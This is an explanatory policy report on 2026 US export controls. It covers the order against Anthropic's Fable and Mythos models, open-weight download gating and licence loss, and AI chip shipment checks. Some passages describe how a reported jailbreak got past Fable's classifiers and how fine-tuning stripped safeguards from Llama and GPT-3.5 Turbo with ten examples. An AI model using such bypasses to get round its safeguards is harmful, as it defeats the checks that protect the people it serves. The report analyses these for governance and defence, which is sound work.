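It would also have needed to know where each person was, because the letter separately required a licence for exports to any destination. If using a model counts as exporting it, as the government assumed, a US citizen's login from Paris needed a licence too, even though she is not a foreign person.

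Anthropic also could not have relied on where its business customers were registered. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes a software company in San Jose, California, whose development team includes Canadians working from Canada. A check of the company's address would have given all of them access.

An imperfect check would have left Anthropic exposed to the penalties. If a service has ten million users, half of them foreign persons, and its check catches 99 per cent of those, 50,000 still get through. Anthropic might have kept the models running for a few customers whose staff it could verify by hand, but the order left no time for that.

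The letter of 26 June made compliance practical by changing what Anthropic had to check. Under the text quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to organisations listed in an annex "and their foreign national employees", or to its own foreign staff. It now had to match an account to a listed organisation, which is much easier for a login system. Lutnick could change the list at any time, so Anthropic also had to be ready to remove an organisation's access.

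The two-week shutdown harmed security as well as business. The UK government's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web. Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the administration had been willing to loosen controls on chips for China while cutting close allies off from the models.

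### Two accounts of the bypass

The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak for Fable, a way around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and that the letter went out after a 24-hour scramble.

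David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the administration's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Other official explanations differed in part. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a jailbreak of Mythos rather than Fable, and said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. A better filter could fix a jailbreak but would not harden those systems. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

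Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June it said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The results it had seen were a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

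Anthropic also explained how a safeguard could fail without exposing anything dangerous. It sets Fable's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its view, Amazon's technique had unblocked something in this safety margin. A more serious jailbreak would unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, the worst kind, would unblock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable by 30 June.

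Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were minor, although the company ran the tests itself and had a product to defend. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could do, because a skilled attacker might have taken it further than Amazon did. Supporting Sacks's claim about a cyber weapon would require a demonstration that the technique can be taken that far, and the government has not published one.

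It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to act. Neither of its two posts mentions a request to fix or withdraw Fable before the letter arrived. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether officials had made such a request of Anthropic and how long it had to respond. The members' letter, released by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them to the same standard.

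Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute about military uses of its models, and some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Even if it was, the jailbreak could still have been serious.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

For the order to be lawful, three things have to be true:

1. Fable and Mythos are items covered by the EAR.
2. Letting a person prompt a model exports the model or releases it to that person.
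3. The legal provisions cited in the letter allow BIS to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Although a model's weights are the easiest part to treat as a covered item, the letter named the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, calls this the first time that Commerce has treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify one.

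The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could also rely on an exclusion for software that a company has widely disseminated. The exclusion fits awkwardly because the public could use Fable but not obtain a copy. But the government would have trouble raising that objection, since a person who never obtains a copy does not seem to have received an export.

The second premise is harder to defend. When someone in Lyon sends a question to a model in Virginia, only the answer goes to France. It is hard to call that a release of the model, since BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not reveal it.

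BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the Mondaq analysis, BIS consistently held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Under that approach, no export occurs when an engineer in Lyon runs American design software on an American server. Companies widely rely on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website after it sent the letter.

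The government might argue that the risk of distillation makes a model different. The Harvard Law Review essay's comparison with object code answers this best for foreign nationals inside the United States, because the object-code exemption concerns deemed exports. The comparison is less help with a user in France. But distillation is a poor reason to restrict that user too, because someone who asks a single question receives almost nothing to train on. A limit on suspicious bulk use would address the problem more directly than a ban based on nationality.

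Rozenshtein also considers a theory in which the controlled technology is the model's answer. For example, Fable might write a working exploit for a user abroad. If the EAR control the attack software that the exploit would help to build, the answer might count as information necessary for developing that software. Anthropic's release of the answer would not be in dispute, because the user would have it on the screen.

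This theory could support restricting exploits, but it would not cover a request for help with a spreadsheet. The Harvard Law Review essay also objects that the order targeted the models without identifying any outputs, and that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access. To justify blocking every prompt, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, so the legal case would depend on the same disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak.

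The two provisions cited in the letter raise further difficulties. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Mondaq analysis accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person regardless of country. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for such controls.

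In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items covered by the EAR. The bill was still pending in late June. Critics of the order infer from the bill that BIS did not already have this power. The bill is some evidence for that, but legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. In November, lawmakers were circulating language for the annual defence bill that would ban China from remotely accessing the most advanced chips, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

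If the Remote Access Security Act became law, it would settle only whether BIS can control remote use. A court might still have to decide whether a model, as distinct from its weights, is a covered item. Based on the arguments published so far, the government could probably require a licence for sending the weights abroad. It has an arguable case for controlling particular answers that help with attacks, but a weak one for controlling every prompt.

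### The lawsuit and the terms for lifting the order

Legion LegalTech, the San Jose company with Canadian developers, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. According to Rasser, Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that other companies building on American AI still face the same threat of disruption. The case ended without a ruling on whether access is an export, so BIS remained free to send the same kind of letter again.

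Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

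For later models, the company also promised to give government testers earlier access to those that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Although the government had restricted access by nationality, it accepted a remedy that filters requests, and none of the measures the company described would distinguish foreign users from American ones.

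Part of the dispute was about how severe a jailbreak must be before a model has to be taken offline, and the industry had no agreed scale. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others can find the technique. Amazon's finding would score low on added capability if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would still require a rule about who acts on the scores.

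On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*, which summarises a New York Times report. Anthropic still limited Mythos to approved US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to add more partners in the US and abroad.

OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement without any reported licence order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The company said it had previewed the model to the government, limited the release at the government's request and told officials which partners were taking part. It called this a short-term step towards wider release. A customer left off the list was in much the same position as one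 barred by a licence requirement, but had no order to challenge in court.

### Is there now a standing process?

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models, the most capable ones in development. Rasser summarises it as a plan for classified tests and a voluntary framework that would let the government evaluate a model up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

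In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether companies could really decline. The administration finished the framework in August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the June order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before releasing them.

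A standing review process therefore exists, but the public can't read its rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the text. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework were big ones, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner's open questions included which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

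The November rule on rented chips removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, from the export control list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. A company preparing a new model in December 2026 had no published threshold for government review, and BIS could still send it an is-informed letter after launch.

Congress had several proposals but had not passed a law. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting, among other changes. Rasser wants an independent agency that could complete an emergency review in 72 hours, impose a temporary remedy suited to the risk, and publish written findings within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might then lead to a patch and closer monitoring while the model stayed available. He acknowledges the fear that industry would capture such an agency,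 but argues that one company's unpublished claims about another already decided the outcome in the June order.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The June order would have failed that test on Anthropic's account of Amazon's jailbreak. It might have passed on Sacks's account, but a judge would have had to see the evidence.

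## Labels on downloadable models

The publisher of an open-weight model can refuse a user only before the user downloads it. Hugging Face hosts many of these models on the largest public model hub, a website that stores models and their descriptions. The hub holds more than two million models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*.

### What happens during a download

A model's page on a hub shows a model card and a licence tag, such as "apache-2.0" or "llama4". *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hub takes the tag directly from a block of settings at the top of the card. The tag and the card show what terms the publisher has chosen, but neither can stop a download.

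By default, a researcher can download a model's files from Hugging Face without any check. A publisher who wants one has to turn on gating, which Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes. The researcher must then log in and agree to share her username and email address with the publisher. Hugging Face approves her as soon as she agrees, unless the publisher has chosen to decide on each request manually.

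The publisher can add questions to the form, including a menu of countries and a checkbox for promising non-commercial use. Hugging Face passes the answers on to the publisher, but its documentation doesn't describe any check that they are true. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), users often need to share only a username and email address.

The researcher must request access in a browser. If she then downloads the model with a script, the script must send an access token, a secret string tied to her account. Without approval, she can see the list of files but not open them, and her script gets a "403" error. One user posted such an error in *Hugging Face Gated Community* after Meta rejected his request for a Llama model, and he could not tell why.

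| Step | What it does | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence tag | Names the publisher's terms | No |
| Model card | Describes the model and perhaps its risks | No |
| Gate with automatic approval | Collects contact details and any extra answers | Only people who won't log in and agree, or whom the publisher has rejected |
| Gate with manual approval | Lets the publisher decide on each person | Yes |
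| Optional EU block | Looks up the location of the user's network address | Yes |
| Access token | Shows the file server which account is asking | Yes, if that account lacks approval |

Approval covers only one person, so colleagues at the same employer are supposed to apply separately. The publisher can later revoke a person's approval, which blocks further downloads. She keeps any copy she already has, and the gate does not prevent her from sharing it with a colleague.

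A publisher with stricter requirements can screen applicants elsewhere and send its decisions to the hub automatically. Meta did this when it first released Llama 2, by having users apply on its own website. The publisher of a high-risk model could check an applicant's employer and ownership the same way before releasing the weights. A newer setting also requires the publisher's own staff to request access to a model, except for administrators and whoever created the page. This setting could help a company obey a rule like the June 2026 order, which covered foreign employees.

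None of these settings is a risk tier. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, have produced an index that grades AI tools for biology by risk. But unless the publisher of a high-risk tool acts on its grade, people can download it through the same steps as a harmless tool, such as a spelling corrector.

### How many licence terms survive

Most popular models have few licence restrictions that could be lost. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 models and found that 61.4 per cent had permissive licences, which allow almost any use if the user keeps the licence text and credits the author. Another 17.8 per cent had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, and 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

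Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, studied what happens to such rules downstream. They collected the details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". Because a name can appear in a comment without the program using the model, they kept only files whose code loaded a model. This left 136,375 software repositories using 6,999 models.

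The team then scanned each repository for licences and compared them with those of the models it used. Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5 per cent) had conflicting licences. In about 97 per cent of the conflicts, a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one.

Repositories were least likely to keep licences written specifically for AI models. These include the Llama licences and the OpenRAIL family, which prohibit uses such as surveillance. Only 0.4 per cent of the repositories that used a model with such a licence kept a licence of that kind, compared with 6.7 per cent for non-commercial licences and 25.3 per cent for copyleft licences, which require derived software to stay under the same terms.

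The 35.5 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues read AI licences as requiring an application to include the model's original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence. They found conflicts in 3.2 per cent of cases when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover use restrictions of this kind, and in 1.1 per cent when they applied the rules from an earlier academic study. The 0.4 per cent figure doesn't depend on this choice, because it measures how often the type of licence stayed the same.

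A repository that omits a model's licence doesn't necessarily let people bypass the model's access gate. It may contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face when someone runs the program. If the model is gated, that person still needs an approved account and a token, but the repository lacks the notice that the model's terms forbid, for example, surveillance.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a newer study by the same group, followed 232,270 chains that each ran from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences carried over in 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has such a licence. Of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence of their own, 314 had dropped StarCoder's.

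The rise from 0.4 to 4.2 per cent isn't evidence of better behaviour, because the newer study included only models that declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on the hub. It also calculated the 4.2 per cent only from chains in which every item had a recognisable licence. Both studies found that almost all the AI-specific terms had disappeared by the time a model reached an application.

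Restrictive licences were also rarely kept through a whole chain, from dataset to application. No type was kept more than 7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for permissive licences. In 62.3 per cent of all chains, at least one item had no declared licence, so the label at the end of those chains had an uncertain basis.

A derivative of a model, such as a fine-tuned or compressed version, usually gets its own page on the hub. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of them, or about 48,000, mostly from restrictive licences towards open ones. Gemma's terms require anyone who passes on a derivative to include Google's agreement, yet Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often took Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain none of Gemma's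 use restrictions.

About 85 per cent of derivatives kept their parent's licence. This figure doesn't measure how many restrictions survived, because many of the parents had permissive licences. A copy of an Apache model that is also labelled Apache is included in the 85 per cent, although there was no restriction to preserve.

In the February 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found that even among 4,077 models tagged with one of three common permissive licences, 95.8 per cent didn't include the full licence text. Someone who copies a model without the text doesn't receive the terms and so can't pass them on. The share missing the text was about 8 per cent for applications on GitHub, where including a licence file is a long-standing custom.

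Some of these losses would be easy to prevent. In the 2025 study, choosing a different licence for the repository could have fixed 86.4 per cent of the conflicts between models and repositories. The July 2026 paper recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub show a model's inherited terms beside its own tag and warn of a mismatch. It also advises publishers who need compliance to add a contract or a gate, since a restrictive licence doesn't enforce itself.

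### Meta's Llama models in the EU

Meta's terms for some Llama models show how a gate and a licence can restrict different people. The policy for Llama 4, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, withholds rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 3.2 and 3.3 have the same clause. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta said the reason was unpredictable European regulation. The clause therefore isn't a danger rating, but a publisher could use the same tools to try to keep a dangerous model out of a region.

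When Meta released Llama 3.2, it restricted access to the multimodal versions on Hugging Face. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on their pages, which said Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU". Hugging Face offers publishers an EU block that works only on gated models and determines location from the user's IP address. Meta's terms, however, depend on where a person lives or where a company is based.

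| Person | Under Meta's terms | What a block by IP address does |
|---|---|---|
| A student who lives in Berlin, at home | No rights to the model | Refuses her |
| The same student on a visit to Toronto | No rights to the model | Lets her through |
| A Toronto resident on holiday in Paris | May use it | Refuses him |
| A Berlin resident working from home for an American company | May use it for that work | Refuses her |

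Meta's guidance extends a non-EU employer's licence to staff living in the EU, but they may not use the model for their own purposes. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* also allows companies based outside the EU to sell products in the EU that contain the models. A student in Berlin can therefore use a Canadian app built on Llama, although she has no right to download the weights herself.

A licence tag isn't enough to determine who is covered either. The policy for Llama 3.3 contains the EU clause, but the 70-billion-parameter version handles only text. A user called ptrdvn had to ask whether the clause applied, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, and Meta's account replied that the model was text only. Software that blocked every European based on the tag "llama3.3" would have wrongly denied them this model.

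Other accounts also host copies. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, on the software company Red Hat's account, is a copy of a multimodal Llama 4 model and is tagged "llama4". A version of its model card stored in May 2025, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct*, lists Meta's licence in its settings but omits the line that activates the EU block. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub doesn't apply the block without that line. The student in Berlin's address therefore wouldn't stop her from downloading this copy, though she would still have no rights under the licence.

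Red Hat's copy isn't an attempt to hide the model's origin. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets people distribute copies if they keep an attribution notice, and it requires users to follow the acceptable use policy. The legal terms can therefore still apply to a copy that has no gate. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that Hugging Face doesn't require copies or fine-tuned versions to have the same gate as the original.

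Users know about the ungated copies. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, someone waiting for access to several Llama models got a reply suggesting an ungated version from another account, unsloth. One reply isn't enough to tell how many people do this, and many of those who do may be entitled to the model and tired of waiting. But someone Meta has rejected can use the same route. In Anderson's terms, the check isn't always invoked, because it protects one page and the model is available from several.

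One suggested remedy is to alter the weights slightly for each person who downloads them, so that the publisher can trace a leaked copy to its source. This might deter approved users from sharing, but it wouldn't retrieve the leaked file. It would also complicate the signed manifests described earlier, since every copy would need its own signature.

### Should developers restrict open weights?

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for tiered release. Under this proposal, a developer would publish a model's weights only with credible evidence that it could manage the risks, and would restrict or withhold models with serious potential for misuse. The paper's best argument is that a developer can't recall published weights, so testers have to find any dangerous ability before release.

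They also point to weak enforcement of licences, citing an allegation that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban on military use. If the allegation is true, the written ban failed, but that doesn't show that a gate would have worked. They cite a separate study which found that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards during fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change.

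Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. But they argue that this doesn't prove the models are safe, because capabilities are growing and developers may learn that a model is dangerous only after releasing it. This is a reasonable case for testing before release, but it doesn't establish how likely the harm is or how much of it a restriction would prevent.

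In *The Open Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting access to open-weight models can move users to models with less supervision. A hospital in a country with few data centres might want to adapt an open-weight model on its own servers. If it can't get the model, it may send its data to a foreign provider or use an unofficial copy. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips used for AI.

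His evidence for displacement is indirect. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Employees who do this are getting round a workplace ban, most likely to save time, and the survey doesn't show what someone refused a high-risk model would do next. He also cites smuggling of AI chips as a sign that buyers find ways round controls. But displacement may be much easier for weights than chip smuggling suggests, because chips have to be physically moved and people can find an ungated model by searching online.

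Gomes has stronger evidence that withholding weights leaves other risks in place. Researchers removed safeguards from both an open-weight Llama model and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning them. Ten examples were enough, and fine-tuning the hosted model cost less than $0.20. After learning of the attack, OpenAI could monitor or shut down its fine-tuning service, but Meta could not monitor or stop the fine-tuning of downloaded copies of Llama.

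The two positions are closer than they first appear. Gomes objects mainly to restrictions that offer no alternative. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users where someone can audit them, but he would prefer to distribute weights widely and put checks in the hardware that runs them. Özcan and colleagues want developers to share capable models under suitable conditions rather than keep them all closed.

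A vetted environment could serve both aims for research. An approved scientist would run experiments on a server controlled by the developer or a public institution, and take away the results but not the weights. This would suit a university laboratory studying how a model fails, but would work less well for the hospital, which needs the model every day and may have legal reasons to keep patient records on its own machines.

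The effect of a restriction also depends on what else people can download if they are refused access. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, which suggests that the gap has since been much smaller for some tasks. A restriction mostly inconveniences honest users if a comparable model is already public. But if the nearest substitute is a year behind, defenders gain a year to repair software or prepare for new threats, provided that nobody leaks the weights.

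Neither side measures what refused users do. Hugging Face could start by counting how many accounts rejected from a gated model later download an ungated copy. The count would be a minimum, since it would miss people who opened a second account or went to another site, but it would be more direct evidence than a survey about office chatbots.

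## Checks on shipments of AI chips

An AI chip, unlike a model file, has to travel from a factory to its user, and several people along the route can open the box or refuse to send it on.

Suppose a company in San Jose sells a data-centre company in Malaysia a server containing eight Nvidia H200s, which are chips for training and running AI models. The seller classifies the server, screens the buyer and applies for a licence if the sale needs one. It then files the shipment's details electronically. Customs officers may hold the shipment, and an officer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may later visit the buyer to check whether the server is there.

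| Step | What someone can test | What rests on someone's word |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The chips' performance, against the maker's data sheet | Whether the seller uses the right export number |
| Screening | The buyer's name and address, against government lists | Who owns the buyer, and who will use the server |
| Licence | The application and, for H200s going to China, a sample of the chips | The buyer's promises about use |
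| Electronic filing | Whether the codes are complete and consistent | Whether they describe what is in the crate |
| Customs | The contents of any crate that officers open | The contents of all the others |
| BIS visit | Whether a working server is on the premises | Whether it will stay there |

### From the seller to the buyer

Sellers classify their own goods, and even large companies make mistakes. In February 2026, the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, Applied's compliance staff had applied the wrong legal test and treated equipment assembled in South Korea as foreign-made rather than American.

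Screening matters most for the Malaysian sale. Companies in Malaysia and Singapore can buy advanced AI chips without a US licence, as NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* explains, but not if their ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. If the seller believes a false statement about ownership, it won't apply for a licence and BIS won't review the sale.

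A seller can also overlook signs in its own records. In 2025 Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced combined penalties of $140 million. BIS said Cadence had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List.

The electronic filing goes through the Automated Export System, and BIS estimates that each one takes three minutes. Software can reject a filing that lacks a required code, but it can't detect that a crate described as computer parts contains H200s. To catch that, someone has to open the crate or have another reason to suspect the sender.

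### Calculating a chip's label

The main number behind a chip's classification is its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would depend on the length the maker chose. Multiplying by the bit length largely removes that effect. BIS uses the highest result the chip can reach at any length.

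The H200's published peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. Export classification 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200 is well above that threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 36,000.

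Nvidia's data sheet also lists a figure of 3,958 trillion for the H200, which assumes that the chip can skip certain zeros in its calculations. Using that figure by mistake would double the TPP to 31,664. BIS's definition excludes this shortcut, so engineers who have read it should get the same answer.

A laboratory can then time the chip on a large calculation. The measured speed will fall somewhat short of the theoretical peak, but it will show whether the chip is roughly what the seller claims. A laboratory can't check a model's compute label this way, because the label rests on the developer's training records. A model's new owner can also fine-tune it into something more capable, which isn't possible with a chip.

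### The terms for selling H200s to China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny a licence to send an H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the B200 doesn't.

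The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States. Covington (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial for the same chips if they come from another country. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before it can send them to China. Eligible chips incur a 25 per cent tariff on entry, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A separate presidential proclamation imposes this tariff. Some press accounts describe it as a share of Nvidia's revenue that the BIS rule requires, but the rule contains no such term.

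The stop in the United States also allows for an independent test. Before each shipment leaves, an outside laboratory has to certify that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed are no higher than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the seller or buyer beyond its fee. It can choose a representative sample from the batch instead of testing every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

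This is the only step where someone outside the sale has to measure the goods. It should catch a seller who puts B200s in a shipment of H200s. A maker might also try to pass off a faster chip as a slower one by limiting it with software that the buyer could later remove. The application includes questions about the chip's peak power consumption and the reason for any change in its specifications since launch, and the answers could help expose this.

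Most of the other conditions depend on statements from the seller or buyer:

- The exports must not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them.
- China and Macau may receive no more than half as much of a product, measured in TPP, as American customers have received.
- The chips must not go to military users or to companies on the Entity List, and those parties must not use them remotely.
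- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers.
- A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation.

The last condition restricts model weights even though they no longer have their own export control classification number. It depends on the buyer because the seller cannot see which models the buyer's customers train or where the weights go. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

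BIS approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips, according to House committee records described in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Under the 50 per cent cap, sellers could have delivered them all only if American customers had received the equivalent of at least 1.76 million. Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, and Alibaba for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted.

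More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Three of those companies, including Alibaba, were not formally on the list when BIS approved their licences, but Tencent had been on it since January 2025. The January rule excludes military users as the export regulations define them and doesn't mention the Pentagon's list, so a listed company can still qualify.

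BIS's vetting of smaller buyers has also drawn criticism. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites a *New York Times* report that one approved buyer, New Matrix, had no apparent activity at its address near Beijing, and that the property managers had no record of the company. Two analysts told the *Times* they believed New Matrix was a front. These findings don't prove that, but an official who visited before approving the licence would probably have questioned the same things. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

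On 14 July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

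By then, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips. The Chinese government, which has no interest in the American label, therefore held back most of these chips at its own checkpoint.

### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers avoid the licence conditions by concealing what the goods are or where they are going. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a set of cases called Operation Gatekeeper. One defendant, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas, had pleaded guilty that October, along with his company, Hao Global. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

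Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes Hao Global's first sale, worth $10.8 million. The company had been inactive for ten years before the sale and operated from a vacant office suite. Hsu had acknowledged in writing that controlled products couldn't leave the country without a licence. In November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the chips, then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

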